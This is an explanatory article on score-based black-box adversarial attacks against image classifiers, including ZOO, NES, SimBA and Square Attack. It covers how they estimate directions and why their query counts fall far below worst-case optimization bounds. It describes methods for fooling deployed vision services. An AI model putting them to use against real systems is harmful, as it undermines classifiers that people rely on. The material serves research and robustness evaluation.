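# Why practical black-box attacks on image classifiers need far fewer queries than worst-case bounds predict

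## How score-based attacks search for an adversarial image

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With image classifiers, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. A score-based black-box attack searches for such a change without access to the classifier's internals. The attacker submits an image, reads the scores the classifier returns, and uses them to choose the next image. Each submission is a query, which takes time and often costs money. General results on optimization without gradients give query bounds that grow with the number of values in the image, which is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 for a common input size. Working attacks need far fewer queries than these bounds predict. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap, all of which depend on how the attacks work.

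### What the attacker sees and wants

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies these attacks as evasion, meaning that the attacker changes the input to a trained model, not its training data. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to query it.

A classifier can be written as a function f that takes an image x, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 (d is the input dimension), and returns one score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. A score-based attacker sees the scores, while a decision-based attacker sees only the label and has a harder job. Real services can fall between these two cases. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google's Cloud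 Vision service, which returned scores for at most ten classes, and those scores did not add up to one.

To tell whether a change helped, the attacker boils the scores down to a single number, the loss. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use the margin:

L(x) = (score of the correct class) − (highest score among the other classes)

The classifier is right while L is positive and wrong once L drops below zero, at which point an untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong label, has succeeded. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label t, so its loss is the highest score among the classes other than t, minus the score of t. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) takes logarithms of the scores before computing the loss, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its confidence on one class and the logarithm reduces that dominance.

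The input gradient g is the vector of derivatives of L with respect to the image's d values. It points in the direction that increases L fastest. A white-box attacker computes g directly and moves the image in the opposite direction.

The size of a change δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to the image, measured in a stated norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a common setting, lets every value move by up to 12.75 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The boundary distance r is the size, in the same norm, of the smallest change that alters the label. If r exceeds ε, no change within the budget alters the label, and if r is much smaller than ε, the attack can succeed with a change well above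 the smallest one.

The best step also depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, the steepest step of a given length is along −g. Under ℓ∞, each value can move by the full step size regardless of the others, so the best step moves every value by that amount, opposite to the sign of its derivative. Projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, repeats such steps and projects the image back into the budget after each one.

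A toy classifier with three inputs makes this concrete. Suppose that near some image x the loss is exactly linear:

L(x + δ) = 0.30 − 2δ₁ + δ₂ + 2δ₃

Then g = (−2, 1, 2), which has ℓ2 length 3, so the shortest change that reduces L to zero has ℓ2 length 0.30 / 3 = 0.10. In ℓ∞, all three values can each move by the full step, so L falls by 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 per unit of step, and r is 0.30 / 5 = 0.06. A black-box attacker knows none of these numbers and can only query L at chosen points.

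### Measuring a slope with two queries

The rate at which L changes along a direction v is the directional derivative, and it equals the inner product g·v. Two queries estimate it, given a small step h:

g·v ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x)] / h

In the toy example, with v = (1, 0, 0) and h = 0.01, the two losses are 0.28 and 0.30, so the estimated slope is −2. Real losses curve, which adds an error roughly proportional to h to this estimate. Querying on both sides of x and computing [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h cancels the leading curvature term and leaves an error of order h². Shrinking h eventually stops helping because limited precision and noise make the estimate unreliable, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) point out in *Prior Convictions*.

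To recover the whole gradient this way, the attacker sets v to each coordinate direction in turn. All d differences share the query at x, so the total is d + 1 queries. Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 × 3 values, which means 268,204 queries. Two-sided differences need 2d queries, or 536,406. Either method gives the gradient at only one point, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

ZOO, an attack by Chen and colleagues, avoids estimating the full gradient at each step. The name is short for zeroth-order optimization, which means optimization from function values alone. The attacker picks a coordinate at random, uses two queries to estimate the slope along it, and updates only that coordinate. Adam, a rule that keeps running averages of past slopes, sets the size of the update. In practice, Chen and colleagues handled 128 coordinates at a time. ZOO sets no fixed limit on the size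 of the change. It minimizes the squared ℓ2 length of the change plus a multiple of the loss, which balances keeping the change small against fooling the classifier. For large images, they also searched over a small noise image, initially 32 × 32 × 3 values, and enlarged it to full size before adding it to the picture. They switched to a finer noise image when progress stalled, and they favoured pixels in regions that had already changed a lot.

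### Averaging random directions: NES

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, is a general method for optimizing without derivatives that Ilyas and colleagues brought to adversarial images. The attacker draws a random direction u, whose d entries are independent normal numbers with mean zero and variance one, measures the slope along u, and multiplies u by that slope. An uphill direction gets a positive weight and a downhill one a negative weight, so either way the product leans towards g. Averaging over n draws gives the estimate

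ĝ = (1/n) Σ uᵢ · [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

where σ is a small step. For a linear loss this is correct on average. Each term is (g·u)u, which is the same as the matrix uuᵀ applied to g, and the average of uuᵀ over many draws is the identity matrix, since the entries of u are independent and have variance one. For a curved loss, ĝ is an unbiased estimate of a slightly different gradient, that of L averaged over a Gaussian cloud of width σ around x. A single draw is still a poor guess when d is large, because it reveals one number about a vector with d entries.

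The attacker then moves every pixel value by a fixed step η against the sign of ĝ, clips the result to the ℓ∞ budget, and repeats the process with new random draws.

Take the toy loss with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08, η = 0.04, σ = 0.01 and two draws per round, rounded to whole numbers. Say the first draw is (−1, −1, 1). The queries return 0.33 and 0.27, so the slope is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. The second draw, (1, 1, 1), returns 0.31 and 0.29, a slope of 1. The estimate is therefore

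ĝ = ½ [3 · (−1, −1, 1) + 1 · (1, 1, 1)] = (−1, −1, 2)

against a true gradient of (−2, 1, 2). The alignment, meaning the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, is only 0.68, and the middle sign is wrong. Stepping against the signs gives δ = (0.04, 0.04, −0.04) and L = 0.18. Three correct signs would have brought L down to 0.10, so the bad estimate still achieved more than half of the possible drop.

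In the next round, suppose the draws are (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with slopes 4 and 3. Then ĝ = (−2, 1.5, 3.5), and all the signs are right. The step cancels the earlier mistake on the second value and takes δ to (0.08, 0, −0.08). The loss is now 0.30 − 0.16 − 0.16 = −0.02, and the label has changed.

In three dimensions this method wastes queries, because the four used in each round would be enough to compute the exact gradient by finite differences. The method makes sense only when d is far too large for that.

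### One basis vector at a time: SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, gave up on estimating the gradient at all. Their intuition was that if the decision boundary is close, the attacker need not be very careful about the direction of travel. Their method, SimBA, starts from a set of orthonormal directions, which all have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and a step size α. The attacker then repeats a short loop:

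1. Pick at random a direction q that has not yet had its turn.
2. Add αq to the image and query. If the loss is lower, keep the change.
3. If not, subtract αq instead and query again, and keep that if the loss is lower.
4. If neither helps, drop q and move on.

SimBA's loss is the probability of the correct class. Its search directions can be single colour values of single pixels or cosine waves across the whole image.

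On the toy loss, with α = 0.07 and the coordinates drawn in the order 2, 1, 3, the attack runs as follows.

| Change tried | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | start |
| add 0.07 to value 2 | 0.37 | reject |
| subtract 0.07 from value 2 | 0.23 | keep |
| add 0.07 to value 1 | 0.09 | keep |
| add 0.07 to value 3 | 0.23 | reject |
| subtract 0.07 from value 3 | −0.05 | keep, label changes |

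The final change is (0.07, −0.07, −0.07). Its ℓ2 length is about 0.121, while the shortest successful change has length 0.10. The attack's change is longer because it moves all three values by the same amount, although the loss is only half as steep in the second as in the others. This run would succeed with a budget of 0.13 but fail with a budget of 0.11.

The directions are at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras, T kept steps of size α produce a total change of length exactly √T · α. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 100 kept steps give a length of 2. Halving the step size allows four times as many kept steps for the same length.

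### Random search with large patches: Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues saw two weaknesses in SimBA: its steps are small, and it cannot undo a bad step because every later direction is orthogonal to it. Their Square Attack uses random search, a method Rastrigin introduced in 1963, which proposes a random change and keeps it if the objective improves. Square Attack follows this method but proposes a new kind of change.

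In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel in each stripe to +ε or −ε at random, so the attack starts at the limit of its budget. At each step, the attacker then places a square window at a random position, picks +ε or −ε for each colour channel, and overwrites the existing change there with those values. After clipping the result to valid brightness, the attacker queries the classifier and keeps the new square only if the loss has dropped. Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, so the attacker can undo mistakes.

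The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. The first squares each cover 5% of the pixels, which makes them about 50 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image. The full schedule halves the area eight times, reducing the width to about 3 pixels.

The square shape comes from an argument about convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small filter over the image. A patch disturbs that layer most where the filter fits entirely inside it, and for a given area, a roughly square patch has the most such positions. For example, a 3 × 3 filter fits in four positions inside a 4 × 4 patch but doesn't fit inside a 2 × 8 patch, which has the same area. The argument only bounds how strongly the first layer can react, so it motivates the design but doesn't prove that the whole network must respond in the same way.

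An ℓ2 constraint limits the total length of the change to the image, so the attacker cannot push each value to a limit independently. The ℓ2 version therefore picks two windows, erases the change in one, and uses the freed length in the other.

Square Attack does not estimate gradients. NES does so by comparing images that differ very slightly, whereas successive candidates in Square Attack can differ by 2ε in thousands of pixel values at once. An explanation of low query counts based on the accuracy of gradient estimates therefore applies much more directly to NES than to Square Attack.

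### From ZOO to the attacks of 2026

Before ZOO, attackers with query access typically trained a substitute model on the classifier's answers, attacked the substitute with white-box methods, and hoped the result would also fool the original. ZOO appeared in August 2017, and *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, lists it as one of the first accepted query-based attacks. The NES attack followed that December, first published as *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017). Bandits, which carries gradient information over from one step to the next, appeared in 2018, and SimBA and Square Attack appeared in 2019. SignHunter, from 2020, estimates only the signs of the gradient.

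Later attacks again used models that the attacker owns, this time to assist the queries. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 29 query-based attacks in one code base and found that the strongest score-based attack was MCG, which combines queries with help from such a model.

Defenders still test against the older attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) evaluated a defence against NES, Bandits, Square Attack, SignHunter, ZO-signSGD (a close relative of NES) and BruSLe, which alters only a few pixels. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) used four of those six.

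New work mostly changes where the search takes place or what shapes it tries. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) builds perturbations from tilted rectangles, which it adds greedily and then refines. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) applies the search rules of NES, SimBA, Square Attack and three other attacks to the internal variables of a diffusion model instead of to pixels. A diffusion model is an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. The method sets no final limit on how much any pixel may change.

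## What the worst-case bounds say and how many queries attacks use

A query bound depends on which functions the method must handle, what each query returns, and what counts as success. These conditions usually differ between theorems about zeroth-order optimization and actual attacks, so comparing the bounds with observed query counts takes some care. Below, τ is the accuracy required in a theorem, since ε already means the perturbation budget.

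### Where the input dimension comes from

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved a standard upper bound on the number of queries. It covers functions of d variables, convex or not, that are bounded below and smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Each query returns the function's value plus random noise. Their method uses on the order of d/τ⁴ queries to find a point where the gradient's length is about τ or less on average. For noise-free values, they credit Nesterov with a bound of order d/τ².

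A short calculation for the noise-free case shows why d appears. Suppose the method draws one random direction u, as NES does, measures the slope g·u with two queries, and moves by −γ(g·u)u. Smoothness limits how much curvature can spoil the step:

expected drop in loss ≥ γ|g|² − (β/2) · γ² · (d + 2) · |g|²

The first term is the average progress along the gradient. The second penalizes the squared length of the step, which is large because nearly all of u is perpendicular to g. The best choice of γ is 1/(β(d + 2)), which guarantees an average drop of |g|²/(2β(d + 2)). A step along the full gradient guarantees a drop of |g|²/(2β), d + 2 times as much.

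If the loss can fall by at most Δ in total, gradient descent needs at most 2βΔ/τ² steps to reach a gradient of length τ. If that bound is ten steps and d = 150,528, the random-direction method may need 1.5 million steps, or 3 million queries. Measuring the gradient coordinate by coordinate at each of the ten steps would take about 1.5 million queries, so by this reckoning random directions save nothing.

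### Lower bounds when the values are noisy

An upper bound leaves open whether a cleverer method could do better. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that for one class of problems none can. Their functions are convex, with typical slope at most G, and the method searches a ball of radius R. Each round draws a random version of the function, which the method may evaluate at two points. After k rounds, with k at least d, every method has an expected error of at least

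(GR/24) · √(d/k)

on some problem in the class. With fewer than d rounds, the error is at least GR/24. Getting down to 0.01 · GR with d = 150,528 therefore takes at least 2.6 million rounds. Duchi and colleagues also give a method whose error matches this bound up to a constant.

The hard functions in the proof are linear. The slope along each coordinate is +δ or −δ, with the sign hidden, and each round adds fresh Gaussian noise to all the slopes. Each wrong sign adds at least a fixed amount to the error, so a method has to find most of the d signs to do well, but a pair of noisy values gives very little information about any one sign. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) uses quadratic bowls with their lowest points at the corners of a cube. The error after T noisy values is again at least of order √(d/T), even though quadratic bowls are among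 the easiest functions to optimize.

A trained classifier may resemble the hard function in one respect. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues knew of no evidence that loss gradients are sparse, so an attacker can't count on a few pixels carrying the whole gradient. But the hidden signs in the hard function are independent coin flips, whereas an image classifier's gradient tends to take similar values at neighbouring pixels. The noise is also mostly missing, because an undefended classifier normally returns the same scores for the same image.

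Without noise, coordinate differences recover every slope of the linear functions with d + 1 queries, and with unlimited precision a single query can be enough. For example, if there are three slopes, each +1 or −1, querying the point (1, 2, 4) gives a different odd number between −7 and 7 for each of the eight sign patterns, which identifies all three signs. No attacker can use this trick on an image, because it would need about 150,000 binary digits of precision, but a proof about exact values still has to rule out tricks of this kind.

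### Lower bounds when the values are exact

Proofs that do so are very recent. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers convex functions with slope at most 1 on a ball of radius 1. It reports that the best earlier lower bound covering randomized methods was of order min(d, 1/τ²). At τ = 0.1 that is on the order of 100 queries, however large the image, so a better algorithm might have removed the factor d from the upper bounds for this class. Zhang and colleagues raised the lower bound to order d · min(d, 1/τ²), apart from a logarithmic factor, which matches known methods. In *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, Kerger (2026) independently obtained a lower bound of order d²/log d for deterministic methods at high accuracy. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol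 Pro found that proof, and Kerger verified it in the proof-checking language Lean.

For smooth functions, a quadratic example shows how the number of queries depends on the dimension d. Let f(x) = (β/2)|x − m|², where the minimum m lies at a known distance R from the start but in an unknown direction. Each exact value of f gives one linear equation for m. After k well-chosen queries, the position of m is known along k directions, but its direction within the remaining d − k dimensions is still unknown. On average, the known components account for a fraction k/d of R², so moving to the point they determine removes the same fraction of the excess loss. Removing 15/16 of the excess therefore takes about 15d/16 queries. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help, because all directions within the remaining dimensions stay equally likely.

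*Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind with an explicit constant. A method needs at least 5d/16 queries if it must get within βR²/32 of the lowest value of every β-smooth convex function with a minimum within distance R of the starting point, and must succeed with probability at least 2/3. This accuracy is not demanding, since the starting value can exceed the lowest value by up to 16 times that much. The bound is 47,040 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image and 83,814 for Inception v3, which takes larger inputs.

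Neural network losses are not convex. For smooth nonconvex functions, *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) shows that finding a point with gradient length τ can take order d/τ² exact function values, provided d is large enough for the accuracy demanded. This matches the noise-free upper bound, so in the worst case the number of queries needed to find a direction is multiplied by the number of steps. The hard function in the proof is a chain of stages that a method must work through in order. Each stage has a new hidden direction, and what the method learns at one stage doesn't reveal the direction needed at the next.

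### NES as a least-squares estimate

These theorems concern a whole search. Ilyas and colleagues asked the narrower question of which unit vector has the largest expected inner product with the gradient g, given a limited number of queries at one image.

Each measured slope gives a linear equation, aᵢ·g = yᵢ, where aᵢ is the direction the attacker chose and yᵢ is the result. With k equations and d unknowns, where k is much smaller than d, infinitely many vectors satisfy all the equations. The minimum-norm least-squares estimate is the shortest of them. It is the projection of g onto the subspace spanned by the measured directions, so it keeps the component of g that the measurements determine and sets the rest to zero.

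In matrix form, with the directions as the rows of A, the two estimates are

least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

NES: Aᵀy / k

The NES and least-squares estimates differ, apart from scale, only by the matrix (AAᵀ)⁻¹, which corrects for overlap between the directions. Random directions in a very high-dimensional space hardly overlap. Each has squared length close to d, while the inner product of two of them is typically around √d, so AAᵀ is close to d times the identity. With 100 random directions on Inception v3, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ should all fall between roughly 0.96d and 1.04d, and the two estimates therefore point in almost exactly the same direction.

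Ilyas and colleagues proved formally that, with suitable scaling, the inner products of the two estimates with g differ by at most order √(k/d) · |g|², up to logarithmic factors. Stated this way, the bound is loose, because the least-squares inner product is only about (k/d) · |g|², but they report that the precise form of the theorem gives an informative bound.

The optimality of least squares is also limited. When there are at least as many measurements as unknowns and the errors are Gaussian, it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. With far fewer measurements than unknowns, it has the lowest variance among estimates that fit the measurements exactly. If every gradient direction is equally likely beforehand, the unmeasured part of g is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Any guess about it is then as likely to hurt as to help, so a blind attacker can't improve on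 least squares.

This optimality no longer holds once the attacker knows something about the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an old estimate is a good first guess for the new gradient. They also found that gradients vary little between nearby pixels. Their Bandits attack uses both facts.

### How many queries the attacks used

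Ilyas and colleagues tested NES and Bandits on Inception v3 with untargeted attacks and a cap of 10,000 queries per image. They ran Bandits once using only information from earlier steps and once also using the pixel similarity. Their reported averages cover only successful attacks, but the table's column for all images counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Norm | Average over successes | Failure rate | Average over all images | Average where NES succeeded |
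|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ℓ∞ | 1,735 | 22.2% | 3,570 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, earlier steps | ℓ∞ | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,734 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, both | ℓ∞ | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,526 | 703 |
| NES | ℓ2 | 2,938 | 34.4% | 5,367 | 2,938 |
| Bandits, earlier steps | ℓ2 | 2,690 | 30.4% | 4,912 | 2,421 |
| Bandits, both | ℓ2 | 1,858 | 15.5% | 3,120 | 999 |

Failed attacks affect the average query counts a good deal. Under ℓ∞, the simpler version of Bandits needed an average of 1,214 queries on the images that NES could solve, against 1,735 for NES. Its average over all the images it solved was higher, at 1,781, because it also solved harder images, which NES's average excludes because NES failed on them. The averages over all images still underestimate the queries needed for full success, because an image that an attack can't solve in 10,000 queries might remain unsolved after 100,000.

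Even so, the query counts are low. NES fooled the model before reaching the query cap on about two thirds of the images under ℓ2 and more than three quarters under ℓ∞. That cap is less than 4% of the 268,204 queries needed to measure a single gradient one coordinate at a time.

Andriushchenko and colleagues later measured even lower query counts after fixing a bug in the Bandits code, which had chosen test images by running the network on inputs without the usual standardization. For the same model, they measured averages of 957 queries under ℓ∞ and 1,486 under ℓ2, with failure rates of 3.4% and 9.8%.

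With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16-BN, which are all standard image classifiers. It failed on at most 0.3% of the images. The median on VGG-16-BN was a single query, so the random stripes that start the attack were enough for at least half of the images. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, the attack needed more queries, averaging 1,100 on Inception v3, and failed on 7.1% of the images.

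The same ℓ2 comparison again shows how an average over only the successful attacks can mislead. SimBA, searching over cosine waves, averaged 651 queries on Inception v3 to Square Attack's 1,100, but it failed on 35.5% of the images. On the images where SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA needed 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

### Why the theorems and the counts can both be right

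A lower bound guarantees only that, for any given method, some function in the class is hard. Every classifier anyone has trained could still be easy, so the query counts in the table don't contradict the theorems. The theorems fail to predict those counts for several separate reasons.

An attack succeeds as soon as the loss drops below zero, however steep the loss still is there, so it doesn't need to reach the lowest point or a flat spot. A flat spot where the loss is still positive is a failure. The number of queries can depend heavily on how far the loss must fall. For the bowl with the input size of Inception v3, removing 15/16 of the excess loss takes about 251,000 queries, while removing 0.5% with the same method takes about 1,340. The fraction an attack must remove depends on how its perturbation budget compares with the distance to the decision boundary.

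Worst-case bounds also have to cover functions built to be hard. These functions spread information as evenly as possible, so that no direction is more promising than any other and old measurements don't help later. In Xia and Yuan's construction, the method has to spend queries on a new direction at every stage. In image attacks, successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9, so old measurements remain useful. Small steps explain part of this similarity, but Ilyas and colleagues report that the correlation persists with steps as long as a typical ℓ2 budget for the whole attack. Bounds that assume some structure of this kind can replace the dimension d with a smaller number.

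The constants matter too, and people tend to omit them when they say that black-box optimization "needs d queries". Kerger's bound of order d²/log d, for example, applies at an accuracy of 10⁻⁷/√d. For a 224 × 224 image that is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, on functions whose values range over at most 2. No attack needs to be nearly that precise. In the bound by Dorn and colleagues, the term that grows with accuracy has a factor of 1/4096 and exceeds 5d/16 only when τ is below roughly βR²/1,600,000. Xia and Yuan's bound has no stated constant, so it gives a growth rate but no query count. The upper bounds depend on β, so they give a query count only after someone has measured or assumed β for the network in question.

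Of the three, the constants seem least likely to explain the whole gap. The 5d/16 bound has an explicit constant and a modest accuracy goal, yet it is still about 48 times the average number of queries NES uses on Inception v3. Most of that difference must come from the goal and the class of functions.

### Square Attack's convergence guarantee

Andriushchenko and colleagues proved a guarantee for the kind of random search that Square Attack uses. If the loss is smooth and the step sizes are proportional to 1/√T, the smallest expected gradient length over T steps is at most a constant times 1/√T. The proof requires the random changes to have zero mean, limited length, and some minimum overlap with every gradient direction.

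Square Attack violates the last condition. Each of its squares uses one sign per colour channel, and a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard sums to zero over every 2 × 2 square, so squares of that size would never reveal it. The guarantee covers a variant that draws a separate random sign for every value inside the square. On ResNet-50, this variant averaged 153 queries, compared with 73 for Square Attack.

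The proof for the variant implies that, with squares that cover 5% of the image and the best possible step size, each query gives an expected drop of at least |g|²/(320βd). This leads to a bound of 320 · dβΔ/τ² queries. In the earlier example, where gradient descent needed ten steps, the bound is about 240 million queries, compared with 3 million for the random-direction method. The bound for random squares is thus about 80 times larger, yet in practice even the variant used far fewer queries than attacks built on random directions.

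The theorem is correct, but the problem it describes differs from the real attack. It assumes a smooth loss, shrinking steps and no perturbation budget, and its goal is a point where the loss is flat. The real attack makes changes of up to 2ε from the start and stops at the first wrong label. The proof's minimum overlap between update and gradient must also hold for every gradient, including those whose signs alternate like a checkerboard. Andriushchenko and colleagues offer a different calculation to explain the attack's speed. If the gradient keeps the same sign across a block of pixels, a square with a single sign overlaps with it far more than a square of random signs does, by a factor of about h for an h × h block with equal slopes. This calculation depends on what the gradients of trained networks look like, which the theorem leaves out.

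## How accurate a search direction has to be

One possible explanation for the low query counts assumes nothing about what gradients look like. If an attacker's perturbation budget ε is much larger than the distance r to the decision boundary, the attack can succeed even by moving in a direction only weakly aligned with the gradient, and finding such a direction takes few queries. Guo and colleagues had this intuition when they designed SimBA. For a linear loss, it can be written as a formula whose predictions are specific enough for experiments to refute.

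### From budget to number of directions

Suppose the loss near an image is exactly linear. As in the earlier toy example, the ℓ2 boundary distance is then r = L(x)/|g|, measured along −g. An attacker who instead travels a distance ε in a direction with cosine c to −g lowers the loss by cε|g|. The label changes if this drop is at least L(x), which means

c ≥ r/ε

A budget of 10r therefore needs an alignment of only 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees, almost perpendicular to the ideal direction. In the toy example, the first NES estimate had an alignment of 0.68, so a straight line along it reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.10/0.68 ≈ 0.147, compared with 0.10 along the best direction.

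To see how much alignment a given number of queries buys, take k random directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and measure the slope g·q along each. The least-squares estimate from these slopes is the projection of g onto the subspace they span, so its alignment with g is its length divided by |g|. Now imagine extending the set to d orthogonal directions. By Pythagoras, the squared cosines between g and all d of them add up to 1, and since the directions are random, each has the same average, 1/d. The k measured directions therefore account for k/d of the squared length on average, and

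c ≈ √(k/d)

Setting this equal to r/ε gives the number of directions the attack needs:

k ≈ d · (r/ε)²

With d = 150,528, an attack with a perturbation budget of 10 times the boundary distance needs about 1,505 random directions, and one with a budget of 20 times needs about 376. If all the slopes share one query at x, these attacks take about 1,506 and 377 queries, whereas estimating the whole gradient takes 150,529. Chance has little effect at this scale, since the alignment from 376 random directions is typically within about 4% of √(k/d).

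This formula depends on the network only through r, so the count would be the same even if the gradient looked like pure noise, with no smoothness and no favoured directions. But a single random direction has an alignment of about 1/388, so a perturbation along it has to be hundreds of times longer than r before it changes the label.

### Keeping only the sign of each answer

SimBA discards most of what a query returns, because it only checks whether the loss went down. To find out what this costs, give all k directions equal weight and choose for each the sign that lowers the loss. The sum of the k signed directions has length √k, and moving along it lowers the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute slopes |g·q|. In high dimensions, the slope along a random direction behaves like a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation |g|/√d. Its absolute value averages √(2/π), or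 about 0.80, times that standard deviation. The alignment is then

c ≈ √(2/π) · √(k/d)

To make up for losing a fifth of the alignment, the attacker needs π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many directions, so 1,505 becomes 2,364 and 376 becomes 591. One bit per direction is therefore nearly as good as the exact slope. Each bit is the sign of the slope along a random direction, not the sign of one of the gradient's d entries.

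### Searching inside a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied the same geometry with full access to the network. They considered the shortest label-changing perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. For a linear classifier, they proved that this perturbation has length about √(d/m) · r with high probability, because the subspace captures a fraction m/d of the gradient's squared length. They extended the result to classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly.

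They then tested the prediction on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, and on two much larger VGG networks with ImageNet photographs. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a random subspace for each image, and divided the length of the shortest perturbation they could find in that subspace by the predicted length. The subspaces ranged from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. The average ratio was always between 1.00 and 1.10. It was highest for LeNet on CIFAR-10 in the smallest subspaces, while both VGG networks averaged 1.04 in their smallest subspaces. The ratio varied more between individual images on MNIST, where the smallest subspaces have only about eight dimensions.

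For a 224 × 224 colour image, a hundredth of the space is 1,505 dimensions. The VGG result therefore directly checks the case where the budget is 10 times the boundary distance, though the measured figure was 10.4 rather than 10. It doesn't count queries, because Fawzi and colleagues could compute gradients inside the subspace, whereas a black-box attacker has to use queries to estimate them.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the law without measuring r. They ran projected gradient descent on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet images, let the attack change only m randomly chosen pixel values, and recorded the success rate for a range of budgets. Under ℓ2, the curves for different m nearly coincided when they plotted success against ε√(m/d). Small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 behaved the same way.

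Under ℓ∞, the curves coincided when plotted against εm/d, without the square root. A linear loss predicts this too, because the drop under ℓ∞ depends on the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is proportional to m when the values are selected at random.

### Counting orthogonal adversarial directions

Budget slack also determines how many separate ways there are to fool a classifier at one image. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for mutually orthogonal perturbations of length ε that each change the label. By their lemma, at most 1/α² orthogonal directions, rounded down and capped at d, can each have a cosine of at least α with a given vector g.

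The upper limit also follows from the Pythagorean theorem. The squared cosines add up to at most 1, so if k of them are at least α², k can be at most 1/α². The k directions reach this limit when g points exactly along their sum, which gives each of them a cosine of 1/√k.

What remains is to put in the right α. Tramèr and colleagues use a loss that the attacker has to raise by some amount γ. A step of length ε with cosine α raises it by αε|g|, so α must be at least γ/(ε|g|). Since γ/|g| is the boundary distance, this is r/ε, the same condition as before, and the number of orthogonal adversarial directions is

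N ≈ (ε/r)²

The paper's formula has this fraction upside down. It sets α to ε|g|/γ, which is greater than 1 whenever the budget exceeds the boundary distance, but the lemma covers only values up to 1. The paper's remark that the number of directions shrinks as ε grows is wrong for the same reason. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives the correct bound.

The query formula becomes k ≈ d/N, where N is the number of orthogonal adversarial directions. With a budget of 10r, N is 100, so k is again 150,528/100, or about 1,505. The attacker succeeds by adding up many directions that are each far too weak alone. Even the best of 150,528 random orthogonal directions typically has an alignment of only about 0.01, a tenth of what the attack needs, so N/d is not the chance that a random direction is adversarial.

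On MNIST, where an image has 784 values, Tramèr and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 5. They found an average of 44.28 orthogonal adversarial directions for a fully connected network and 15.18 for a convolutional one. For these counts, the formula gives boundary distances of about 0.75 and 1.28, and roughly 18 and 52 random directions for a black-box attacker.

An independent measurement agrees fairly well with the convolutional figure. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found a median boundary distance of 1.39 for another convolutional MNIST network, which predicts 13 directions. The fit is worse for the fully connected network. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 along the gradient for a similar one, which predicts only about 9. Averaging probably explains part of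 the difference, because the number of directions N grows as 1/r², where r is the distance to the boundary, so a few images very close to the boundary can dominate the mean. Some images had more than 200 directions, which would put the boundary within 0.35 of them.

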